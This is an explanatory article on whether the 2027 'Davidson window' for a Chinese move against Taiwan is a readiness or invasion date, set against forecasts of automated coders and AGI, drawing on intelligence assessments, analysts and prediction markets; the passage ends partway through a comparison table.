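# The 2027 Taiwan invasion window and forecasts of advanced AI

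## What are the two timelines, and why are they discussed together?

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people, about 130 km from the Chinese coast at the strait's narrowest point. The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims it as its territory. US officials have named 2027 as the year by which China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), should be able to take Taiwan. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) put major breakthroughs around the same time. The two timelines arose independently. Analysts discuss them together because a government that expects AI to shift the balance of power could have a reason to fight before the shift or to wait for it.

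The military date is a readiness date, by which a force should be able to fight, not a date on which it plans to attack. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, says that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Taiwanese defence experts made the same distinction between capability and decision when they spoke to the Taipei Times about the "Davidson window", the period up to 2027 named after Admiral Philip Davidson, a former US commander in the Indo-Pacific. The AI dates are less precise because they are forecasts, many of them from people inside the industry, and depend heavily on which milestone the forecaster means.

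### Taiwan's status and American ambiguity

The dispute over Taiwan dates from the Chinese civil war. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a background paper for members of the US Congress, Japan held the island as a colony from 1895 until its defeat in 1945. The Republic of China, which governed the mainland at the time, then took control. In 1949 that government lost the civil war to the Communists and retreated to Taiwan, and the Communists founded the People's Republic of China (PRC) in Beijing. Taiwan's leaders ruled under martial law until 1987. Voters first chose a president directly in 1996, and since 2000 the office has passed peacefully between the two main parties three times.

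Beijing regards unification with Taiwan as unfinished business. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has promised to strive for "peaceful reunification" but says China "will never promise to renounce the use of force". Taiwan's government says the island's people must decide its future. President Lai Ching-te calls Taiwan a sovereign country, while the main opposition party, the Kuomintang, wants more engagement with Beijing and remains open to eventual unification with a democratic China. According to The Independent, most Taiwanese favour the status quo, in which Taiwan is independent in practice but has not declared independence.

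The United States recognised the Republic of China as the government of all China until 1979, when it switched recognition to Beijing. It "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China but did not endorse it, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan*, US policy still treats the island's final status as undetermined. The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed the same year, commits Washington to supply Taiwan with defensive arms and to maintain its own capacity to resist an attack on the island, but does not commit it to use that capacity. For decades presidents have declined to say whether they would use it, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

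At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi asked President Trump whether the United States would defend Taiwan. Trump said he answered "I don't talk about that", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Refuses to Commit to Defending Taiwan After Xi Raises It Directly*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said US policy had not changed. Trump has nonetheless unsettled Taipei by calling a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a good "negotiating chip" with Beijing, and the package was still awaiting his approval in November 2026. Polls over the past five years show that roughly half of Taiwanese people expect American soldiers to come if there is a war and half do not, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026).

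US policy is ambiguous and no treaty specifies how the United States would respond to an invasion, so Beijing has to estimate that response, along with its own chances if the Americans do intervene. Anything that might change those estimates over the next few years, including AI, could affect its decision.

### Kinds of military action

"A Taiwan war" can mean several different operations, of which an invasion is the largest. The PLA would have to cross the strait, break through the shore defences, hold a beachhead and build up enough troops to seize key targets. Focus Taiwan's *China may see full attack as best unification option* (2025) reports that US defence officials consider this the most decisive option and also the riskiest, and that they believe Chinese leaders remain unsure the PLA could succeed while also holding off the United States. The Korea Times' *Taiwan says 'unpredictable'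 China strengthens air, sea control nearby* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Taiwan's government judged that Beijing lacks the capability for an amphibious assault and that recent Chinese drills have all centred on controlling the sea lanes. Taipei was assessing China's present capability, so its judgement is compatible with the Pentagon's, which concerns a goal for the end of 2027.

In a blockade, the PLA would use ships and aircraft to cut off Taiwan's imports for weeks or months, probably alongside missile strikes, until Taipei negotiated or surrendered. China would avoid a landing, at least at first. But *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that Beijing might have to escalate to an invasion anyway if Taiwan held out or US forces intervened. Other options US officials list are a campaign of missile and air strikes without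 a landing or blockade, and coercion short of war, which could include cyberattacks.

A quarantine looks similar on a map, but China's coast guard and other law enforcement agencies would run it, with the navy in the background, to show that Beijing controls traffic to the island. Food and medicine could keep flowing. One scenario in CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* begins with a customs announcement that all cargo ships bound for Taiwan must file declarations with Chinese authorities, starting in 48 hours. China then posts more than ten patrol vessels off Kaohsiung, the port that handled an estimated 57 percent of Taiwan's maritime trade in 2022. Over a week, they stop and search one or two ships. If about three quarters of shipping companies comply, Beijing has largely achieved its aim and can declare the operation over whenever it likes.

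A quarantine would be hard for Taiwan's friends to respond to because nobody would clearly have started a war. When CSIS surveyed experts, only 13 percent of the Americans and 9 percent of the Taiwanese were "completely confident" that the United States would intervene militarily against one. Shortly after China's large drills of May 2024, CSIS analysts, drawing on tabletop exercises, judged a quarantine more feasible and more likely in the near term than a blockade or an invasion.

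China could also seize one of the outlying islands that Taiwan governs. Kinmen, which has about 60,000 civilians, is less than two kilometres from Chinese-controlled territory at its nearest point, but it is well fortified and an assault there would be bloody. The Asia Society's *Taiwan Strait Crises* points instead to uninhabited islets in the Matsu group further north, where Chinese troops could land without firing a shot. Taiwan would then have to choose between firing first over an uninhabited islet and accepting a new PLA outpost. The United States has never promised to defend the Matsus. China could use the Penghu islands, on Taiwan's side of the strait, as a staging post for an invasion, so Taiwan would be much more likely to fight for them.

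These differences matter because forecasts often count only an invasion. A low probability of invasion could be right even if the Chinese coast guard were deciding which ships dock at Kaohsiung. The operations would also affect the chip trade differently. Taking an empty islet would not interrupt any factory, whereas a long blockade could stop most of Taiwan's products from leaving the island.

### The AI milestones

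Three terms recur in the AI forecasts, and people often slide between them.

An automated coder is an AI system that can do all of an AI company's programming well enough to replace its human programmers. Forecasters single it out because much of AI research consists of writing and running code, so such a system might speed up later advances in AI. It could still be poor at many other jobs.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a broader term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI, so two forecasters who give the same year for it may be predicting rather different systems. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) calls it "a loosely defined term". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans across most fields.

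The three milestones have different implications for a military planner. An automated coder matters mainly because it affects who leads in AI development. Superintelligence under one government's control is what most people mean by a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. People disagree about how long it would take to get from one milestone to the next, so a forecast of automated coders in a given year does not settle when, or whether, anyone would gain such an advantage.

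### What ties the timelines together

The most obvious link between the two timelines is that Xi's order for the PLA to be ready by 2027 falls in the same few years as many industry predictions of AGI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who work at two Washington research centres, point out that the same period includes the Chinese Communist Party's next congress, in late 2027, and presidential elections in Taiwan and the United States in 2028. The overlap alone proves very little. Su Tzu-yun, a researcher at a military-funded institute in Taipei, told the Taipei Times that Davidson's timeframe rested on Xi's modernisation goals and the Chinese political calendar, neither of which has anything to do with AI laboratories.

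Chips also connect the two timelines. Training and running modern AI systems takes enormous amounts of computing power (compute), and nearly all the advanced chips that provide it are made in Taiwan. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips, while American companies depend on them. An attack on Taiwan could therefore damage the American AI effort, whether or not that was its purpose.

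The remaining link is military. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that the PLA is already working AI into autonomous systems, operational planning and battlefield simulations. The American side expects larger changes. David Sacks, then Trump's "AI czar", said that neither country "can take the risk" of the other developing a decisive advantage in AI. His remark illustrates how some officials think, but it is weak evidence that such an advantage is achievable.

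### Closing and opening windows

A driver with half a tank of petrol has a reason to fill up today if she hears that the price will jump at midnight, and a reason to wait if she hears that it will drop.

A government faces a closing window when it expects its position to worsen, so that acting now looks better than acting later. It faces an opening window when it expects the same action to become easier later. Neither matters to a government that would not consider attacking. Even for one that would, a closing window is a reason to attack only if attacking now also looks better than never attacking.

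Powers-Riggs and Bresnick apply the idea to chips. TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, is building factories in Arizona, but they think the United States is unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Until then, they argue, Beijing might see a "shrinking window of opportunity" in which cutting off Taiwan's factories would still slow American AI considerably. A Chinese leader could instead see an opening window in the same decade if he expected China's own chips and AI systems to improve enough to make a later operation easier. American officials can see windows too, since they also have to guess whether waiting would help or hurt them.

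Davidson used "window" in a different sense from all of these. He was describing when an outside observer should worry, while a closing window is a government's own belief that its opportunity to act is passing.

### What AI can do, and what leaders expect of it

AI could affect a war over Taiwan through its military uses and through leaders' expectations of it. It could guide drones, find submarines, and help plan or repel a landing, but a military would need working systems and the knowledge to use them. Leaders' expectations could influence their decisions whether or not those expectations were accurate. If Xi came to think that American AGI was two years away and would leave China permanently weaker, he would see limited time to act. He would not feel that pressure if he thought the talk of AGI was hype.

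Most of the argument about 2027 and AI is about expectations. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick conclude that what matters most is how top leaders in both countries perceive AI. This seems right for the next few years, since the PLA's readiness date may arrive well before any AI system strong enough to decide a war. It also makes the question hard to answer, because the beliefs of China's top leaders are difficult to observe. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think it debatable whether Xi regards AGI as imminent, and they expect political considerations to outweigh AI in any decision on Taiwan. The danger they describe is what Beijing might do if it changed its mind.

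Public diplomacy gives only faint clues about whether Xi connects AI with Taiwan. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he proposed cooperation on AI and warned of "great turbulence" if Washington mishandled Taiwan. The two subjects appear as separate items in the Chinese account that ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) draws on. That is weak evidence that he sees them as unrelated, because he would have little reason to tell Trump if he did connect them.

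## Is 2027 a date for invasion or for readiness?

The 2027 date entered the debate through Admiral Davidson's answer to a senator in March 2021, although he neither named the year nor predicted an invasion. US intelligence officials later said that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027 but had not decided to attack. The evidence favours reading 2027 as a readiness date, and US officials now think an invasion that year is unlikely. There is a separate dispute over whether Xi has reasons to strike soon anyway, which rests mostly on argument because nobody outside Beijing can observe his thinking.

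### Davidson's six years

Davidson was close to retirement as commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific when he testified on 9 March 2021. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Senator Dan Sullivan lists what he saw as a year of alarming Chinese behaviour, including a border conflict with India, an embargo against Australia and the crushing of dissent in Hong Kong. He then asks how this affects Davidson's timeline for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait.

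Davidson cited the ships, aircraft and rockets China had fielded, the way it was advancing them, and the behaviour Sullivan had listed. China had long said it wanted to supplant American leadership by 2050, and he feared it was moving that target closer. He said Taiwan was one of its ambitions before then, and that "the threat is manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years".

Six years from March 2021 is March 2027. Sullivan asked about a conflict, but Davidson answered about a threat, which could exist as soon as the PLA was able to invade, even if it never did. He did not explain why he chose six years or mention any order from Xi.

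Newspaper headlines soon described the threat as a possible attack. The Taipei Times ran *China could attack by 2027*, and the Inquirer ran *Top US commander fears Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2027*. Both articles quoted Davidson's sentence accurately further down.

Davidson moved closer to the headline version that September. By then retired, he told Nikkei Asia that a choice to use force was becoming "much more probable within the next six years" because Xi's political future would come up for decision in 2027. In March he had mostly described Chinese capabilities and ambitions, but now he was making a claim about when Xi might choose war. McKinney and Harris (2024) quote the September remark in *Deterrence Gap*, a US Army War College monograph, as an example of a common American view.

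### The order to the PLA

The claim that Xi had set a date came from the CIA, whose deputy director, David Cohen, said in September 2022 that Xi wanted the PLA to be capable of taking Taiwan by 2027 but had not decided to use that capability. The agency's director, William Burns, repeated the claim at Georgetown University in February 2023. *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard* (Moore) cites a Reuters report in which Burns said the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027. Burns stressed that this did not mean Xi had decided to attack in 2027 or any other year, according to *2027「戴維森窗口」將至 戴維森：「希望我是錯的」* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

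Beijing has never publicly confirmed the order, and the CIA has not published the intelligence behind it. Outsiders can see only that the date would suit Xi, because 2027 is the centenary of the PLA's founding and he has made modernising it a priority. John Culver, who analysed East Asia at the CIA for 35 years, writes that senior US officials came to describe 2027 as the year by which Xi wants to complete the "material preparation" for major combat operations, rather than as a deadline for invasion.

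Public discussion often confused a date for readiness with a date for invasion. Culver recalls that the US security establishment "appeared fixated" for several years on 2027 as Xi's deadline for using force. When US intelligence agencies said in March 2026 that China had no current plan to invade in 2027, some journalists took this as a retraction. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) said the agencies appeared to walk back a Pentagon projection that Beijing wanted to take the island by force as early as that year. But the Pentagon had described what China expected to be able to do. Ma and Hiciano's *China Has No Plans To Invade Taiwan in 2027*, for the broadcaster TaiwanPlus, reported that the new assessment went against the idea that Xi had told his military to be ready by 2027. The assessment is compatible with such an order, because a leader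 can tell his forces to be ready for a war he has no plan to start.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, wrote more carefully that the assessment contradicted "a widespread interpretation" of what Burns had said. This wording does not imply that Burns's statement itself was wrong.

### What the date did to US budgets

The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Beijing accused Davidson of hyping the threat to inflate American defence spending. Davidson was seeking more money. Earlier in the same exchange, Sullivan had asked whether he needed the full $4.6 billion for the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, a programme to strengthen US forces in the region, and Davidson said yes. According to The Washington Times (2021), his most pressing need was a missile defence system for Guam, a US island with major bases. His budget request doesn't show that he was wrong about the threat, and Burns, who had no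 Pacific fleet to fund, later made a similar claim about 2027.

Congress had created the initiative before Davidson gave his window, in the previous year's defence authorisation act, and Sullivan reminded the hearing that both parties had supported it. Davidson's six years gave its backers a deadline to cite. Mint's *How one man's prediction fueled fears of a 2027 Taiwan invasion* credits the prediction with shaping military strategy and spurring "billions of dollars in spending". That may well be right, but China's military build-up was already a reason to spend more, and it is hard to say how much of the money would have come without his prediction.

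The date's effect on military planning is easier to see. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, treats 2027 as the deadline for his forces to be ready. Under the Army Ready Forward programme, he has been rotating troops, equipment and supplies through the island chains nearest China. A deadline a few years away also favours projects that can be finished in time over those that take a decade, which would do harm if the danger came in the 2030s. Liu (2026) warns in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that countdowns shape budgets and military postures, so getting the timeline wrong has serious consequences.

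### What US officials said in 2026

In their Annual Threat Assessment of 18 March 2026, the US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2026). They expected Beijing to spend 2026 setting the conditions for eventual unification short of conflict. China does publicly tie unification to its goal of "national rejuvenation" by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, but that is more than two decades away.

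The wording is narrow, since "currently" allows for a change of plan and "invasion" doesn't cover a blockade, a quarantine or the seizure of an islet. The agencies also said the PLA was still developing plans and capabilities to take Taiwan by force if ordered to. They called its progress "steady but uneven", the phrase they had used a year earlier, according to Dawn.

The public version gives outsiders little to check. The Star noted that the document did not give the reasoning for its judgement on Taiwan, and a review in The National Interest (2026) complained that the agencies had hedged on which kind of Taiwan crisis was most likely.

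In a Reuters report of 1 October, published by The Straits Times as *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028* (2026), two current US officials, one former official and another person familiar with the matter said anonymously that they thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. Their main reasons were that Xi's anti-corruption campaign has delayed the PLA's preparations and that Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. They said Xi has not withdrawn the 2027 goal.

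The campaign has reached the top of the armed forces. The Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the PLA, has shrunk from seven members to two active ones, including Xi. The sources said the PLA probably achieved less in 2025 than it had intended. Its exercises that year were smaller and less threatening than in previous years. They recovered somewhat in 2026, but one official suggested that Chinese officers were dissatisfied with their readiness.

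Four weeks later, at a conference in Honolulu, someone asked Clark whether the Davidson window still mattered. "The answer for us at USARPAC [U.S. Army Pacific] is yes," he said. According to ChinaTechNews's *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026), he said that 2027 is a deadline for preparedness, not a forecast of when fighting might begin, and that his command would keep modernising after it. Clark's support for the date is not an independent check on it, because he was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare the testimony.

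These statements can all be true. Burns described an order Xi had given, while the intelligence agencies described what Xi currently plans to do with the force he ordered. Reuters' sources estimated how likely an invasion is before 2028, and Clark discussed when American troops must be ready.

Clark has a good reason to keep preparing even if he accepts the intelligence judgement. Xi could change his mind in far less time than it takes to move an army's equipment and supplies across the Pacific, so Clark would probably be too late if he waited for evidence of a decision to invade. Analysts who spoke to KEYT expected the March assessment to make little difference to how the United States, China or Taiwan prepares for war.

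The delays that Reuters' sources described are harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's 2025 report. But the Pentagon was reporting what China expected, and the PLA can fall behind a goal that Xi still holds.

In a November 2026 podcast interview, Davidson said he hoped his warning was wrong, and that if it was, it would mean the measures taken by the United States and other governments had worked. UDN's *2027年逼近！「戴維森窗口」本尊再談中國犯台風險：希望我是錯的* reports the remarks and notes that he is now a director of AeroVironment, a defence contractor. Deterrence could explain a peaceful 2027, but so could a Chinese leader who never meant to invade that year, and the absence of a war would not show which was the reason.

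### The argument that Xi should hurry

Moore, a professor of government, concludes that an invasion is more likely than not before the Communist Party's congress in October 2027. Writing in a journal of the US Air Force's Air University after Trump returned to office in 2025, he imagines Xi tracking 13 indicators and asks of each whether delay would help or hurt China. He finds that only the PLA's preparedness and China's weak economy favour waiting, and that the other 11 would get worse for Xi if he delayed beyond one to three years.

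His list is useful because each item can be tested.

| Moore's indicators | His reading | How the reading holds up |
|---|---|---|
| PLA preparedness | Wait | The purges have delayed it, so the reason to wait is stronger. |
| China's weak economy | Wait | Moore concedes that a struggling economy could also tempt Xi to gamble. |
| Taiwanese identity | Hurry | By 2022 only 3.6 percent of Taiwanese called themselves Chinese. The trend is real but points to no particular year. |
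| China's ageing population | Hurry | Moore himself says it may not weigh heavily in the next few years. |
| Chips (two indicators) | Hurry | Moore expects factories abroad to ease the loss of Taiwan's within two or three years. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think US independence unlikely before 2030. |
| US support for Taiwan (two) | Hurry | Trump has held up the $14 billion arms package since May 2026. |
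| Hypersonic missiles (two) | Hurry | China has a lead, but Moore gives no date by which US defences would end it. |
| US–China relations and Xi's view of US intentions (two) | Hurry | The March 2026 assessment says Beijing remains deeply suspicious but wants a stable economic relationship. |
| Taiwan's 2024 election | Hurry | The 2028 election now gives Beijing something to wait for. |

Eight of the 11 indicators for hurrying form four pairs, and the two indicators in each pair describe much the same trend. If each pair counts once, the score falls from 11 against 2 to 7 against 2. Counting also gives every indicator the same weight, although they differ greatly in importance. A shift in Taiwanese identity might make Xi want to invade, but he could not do so without an army able to cross the strait. One indicator for waiting could reasonably outweigh all the others.

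Moore's comparison also assumes that Beijing intends to use force at some point. It applies much less to a leader who would rather avoid war altogether, which is how US intelligence agencies describe Xi.

Moore's best argument is that Xi may overrate his own forces. His subordinates have learned from the purges that bad news is dangerous, so they may tell him that the PLA is readier than it is. He could then attack even though outside experts think he should wait. However, Xi has been removing his top commanders, which he would have had less reason to do if he trusted their assurances. The intelligence agencies also say that Chinese officials recognise how risky an invasion would be. The risk Moore describes could still grow as Xi promotes replacements who owe their jobs to him.

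McKinney and Harris make a longer-term case. They argue that the risk has grown because the things that once deterred Beijing have decayed and because China now gains less from restraint. They point to four trends:

- The "One China" formulas, which let Beijing, Taipei and Washington live with their disagreement, are losing their force.
- China's economic growth is slowing.
- The United States is cutting China off from advanced chips and moving chip production home.
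- The military balance gives China an opportunity that is now closing.

They judge an invasion likely within ten years of January 2024. The US military uses "likely" to mean a probability of 51 to 80 percent, and they put theirs towards the top of that range, with moderate confidence. This is a minority position. In a survey they cite, 63 percent of experts thought an invasion possible within ten years, but only 10 percent thought it likely.

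Even McKinney and Harris's estimate is not specific to 2027. An 80 percent chance spread evenly over ten years would be about 15 percent a year. They do not spread it evenly, since they see the mid-to-late 2020s as a potential period of high risk, but they also think better deterrence could lower the risk. They want Taiwan to take the lead in deterrence because American threats to fight for the island will always be open to doubt.

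Their four trends do not all clearly point to war. They count slow growth as a reason for Beijing to act, whereas Moore counts economic weakness mainly as a reason to wait. Both effects are plausible, and the economic figures alone cannot show which would matter more to Xi.

The evidence on the military balance is also mixed. Davidson lists improvements since 2021 that support the idea of a closing window: US missiles in the Philippines, a Japanese defence budget rising from 1 to 2 percent of GDP, and a year of military service for Taiwanese conscripts. Taiwan's legislature has also passed a six-year budget of about $7.3 billion for drones and other unmanned systems, according to *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (Ha, 2026). However, a Washington consultancy found that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to CBS News' *China's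 military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). Higher spending does not prove that the PLA can land on a defended beach. But if China's forces are still improving faster than those of its opponents, waiting helps Beijing and the window is not closing.

### The argument that Xi can wait

The most obvious reason to wait is that an invasion might fail. Taiwan's mountains and its crowded western coast would complicate a large landing. One of the officials Reuters quoted said that "way too many pieces" were still missing for what might be the hardest military operation since the Allied landing in Normandy. A failed landing could also hurt Xi far more at home than waiting another decade would.

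When Culver wrote, about two years before 2027, the PLA had not yet held a realistic exercise combining all the forces it would need for a major landing or blockade. But the Pentagon found that in 2024 China had "tested essential components" of its Taiwan options, including strikes on sea and land targets and closing off key ports, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Culver still described some of the PLA's recent advances as surprising and troubling, and warned that new equipment would make it harder to tell a show of proficiency from preparations for combat.

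In *The Davidson window closes*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) goes further and calls a seaborne invasion impossible. He argues that recent wars have shown how easily forces on land can sink or drive off ships. Russia's Black Sea Fleet has retreated from Ukraine, and the US Navy could not secure the Red Sea. He sees no reason the PLA should do better at protecting the civilian ferries that would carry many of its troops.

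These examples show that the crossing would be dangerous, but "impossible" is too strong. China could attack Taiwan's launchers with missiles and aircraft for days or weeks before any ferry sailed, and the strait is within easy range of its coast. Quiggin also says a blockade is easy to impose from land. China has a great deal of land near Taiwan, so if he is right about ships, an invasion looks less likely and a blockade more feasible. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned in its 2026 report that China is developing the ability to blockade or quarantine the island to get what it wants without a full invasion, according to UDN's *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓*.

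Liu points to construction in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan where he grew up. An airport is expanding three kilometres from Kinmen, and new railways and industrial parks are going up along the coast. He reads this as a sign of patience, though he accepts that it does not prove war impossible. The evidence is fairly weak, because officials in Fujian would want growth whatever Xi's plans were, and an army can use airports and railways too.

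In an Asia Society report published on 1 December 2026, David Finkelstein, a retired US Army officer who studies China, offers six possible reasons why Beijing has not attacked. As World Journal's *亞洲協會報告：2027年非北京設定武統台灣期限* summarises them, China's leaders may still prefer peaceful unification, think time is on their side, believe their current pressure is working, fear the political consequences of defeat, doubt the PLA's ability to fight, or expect the United States to intervene. Only the last concerns American power, so Xi might hold back even if he doubted that Washington would fight. He might also attack despite American strength if several of the other reasons weakened together.

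Moore and Finkelstein disagree most directly about whether time is on Xi's side. Moore thinks Xi's position is deteriorating in nearly every respect, while Finkelstein thinks Xi may believe the opposite. Xi's behaviour so far fits Finkelstein's account better, but it would look much the same if he were in a hurry and his army were not ready.

### The 2027 congress and the 2028 elections

Davidson and Moore both expect the Party Congress in late 2027 to put pressure on Xi. He will probably seek a fourth term as party leader, and Moore argues that taking Taiwan would silence critics who resent how long he has ruled. But Culver, who also regards the congress as important, thinks Xi will probably win that term anyway. If so, invading before the congress would risk a position he already expects to keep, since the invasion could fail.

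Some Chinese officials hope Taiwan's January 2028 election will produce a government more open to unification, according to Reuters' sources, and an attack in 2027 would throw away that chance. One official said the danger could rise after the election if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, won a fourth consecutive term, especially under President Lai.

The officials were less sure how much the US presidential election of November 2028 matters to Beijing. Three of Reuters' sources thought China might want to see the result, since American voters have grown more hostile to military action abroad. One official doubted the election would be decisive, because Beijing sees both parties as largely aligned on Taiwan.

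Lyle Morris, a former Pentagon official now at the Asia Society, also thinks Xi still hopes for peaceful unification and believes time is on his side. Morris thinks this belief depends heavily on Taiwanese politics and that the 2028 election result will affect it. A fourth straight win for the Democratic Progressive Party would therefore weaken one of Xi's main reasons for patience just as the PLA passed its readiness date, and in the same years that many forecasters expect major advances in AI.

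## Which is likely to come first, a Taiwan war or the AI milestones?

If the forecasters who expect an automated coder around 2028 are right, it will probably arrive before any war over Taiwan. The order is much less certain for AGI, because current forecasts run from 2027 to 2050, and a later arrival leaves more time for a war to start for reasons unrelated to AI. The evidence on both sides is judgement, drawn from individual forecasts, market prices and surveys. Some of the Taiwan markets are so small that one determined trader could move their prices.

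### When forecasters expect the AI milestones

The most detailed forecasts of an automated coder come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The group defines the milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, so he thinks the milestone is as likely to come before then as after. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI systems had improved at long programming tasks faster than either expected.

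In August 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier again and added new ways of estimating them. One starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo puts it at 2 today, thinks the part above 1 doubles every five months, and expects an automated coder at an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

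Kokotajlo's starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic employees surveyed in April put their own uplift at about 4, while a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the milestone by only about a year. The doubling time matters more. If it is ten months instead of five, the same calculation puts the milestone in early 2030.

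The AI Futures Project also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from the length of programming task that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. A third member, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident and lowered his result, a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030, to 60 percent.

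As a separate check, the group compares events with *AI 2027* and estimates that progress is at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of that pace and in early 2028 at 60 percent.

Forecasts of AGI are more spread out. In July 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts for accuracy, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the more demanding "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. Its expert panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if they do. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

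Part of this gap comes from different definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system could replace programmers well before it could do that. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

The AI companies' own dates are among the earliest. Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the chance of that at around 6 percent, using a more precise definition because the prediction could not be tested without one. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. That date is a goal and not necessarily a forecast, and companies that need to raise money have reasons to set ambitious goals.

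It may also be unclear when an AI milestone has been reached. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time on some programming tasks that would take a person years, provided the results are easy to check. The same systems might reach 90 percent reliability only on tasks that would take a person hours or days. Officials could therefore disagree about whether such a system is an automated coder or an unreliable assistant.

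### The odds of a conflict over Taiwan

Most of the published odds concern an invasion. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) collects Metaculus forecasts for several dates. Forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2028 at 20 percent in July 2025, 15 percent in October and 10 percent in November. Having four fewer months in which an invasion could happen would explain only two or three points of that drop, so most of it came from forecasters revising their views. For later dates, the July 2025 odds were 30 percent before 2030 and 41 percent before 2035.

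Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32 percent in March 2026. Its 959 traders bet play money, and the market resolves the same way as the Metaculus question. A Manifold commenter quotes the Metaculus criterion as at least 1,000 PLA personnel deployed to Taiwan to put the main island under Beijing's rule, so seizing Kinmen alone would apparently not count.

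Traders on Polymarket, who bet real money, put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 15.5 percent in mid-June 2026, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026), and at 13 percent in late July, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*. Few people trade this contract, and only about $916,000 had changed hands since it opened. Trading on one day in July came to $16,400, and Orrery advised treating that day's price move as low-confidence. TradingPedia took a week without price movement as a sign of steady consensus, but it could equally mean that hardly anyone was paying attention.

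A shorter-term bet, on an invasion during 2026, attracted far more money: nearly $26 million by May, when its price was 7 percent, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). In January, when the price was 13 percent, one account held "yes" shares worth about $108,300, according to Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026). A stake of that size would equal nearly half of all the money on offer in the end-2027 market in July.

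The probability of a blockade is harder to estimate. Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) gives 40 percent before 2030 and 70 percent before 2035, but from only about 90 forecasters. Those odds were the same in June, October and November 2025, while the odds of an invasion before 2028 halved. The more likely explanation seems to be that few forecasters updated their answers, though they may have thought the news affected only the odds of an invasion.

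Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by an American policy research organisation, were far less worried. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a consensus probability of 1 percent, based on 18 forecasts, that the PLA would invade, blockade or attack the main island between December 2025 and June 2026.

The table sets the two kinds of forecast side by side. Dates for the AI milestones are medians unless the entry says otherwise.

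| Event | Forecaster and date of forecast | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 |
| Automated coder | Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Same | Mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Same | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
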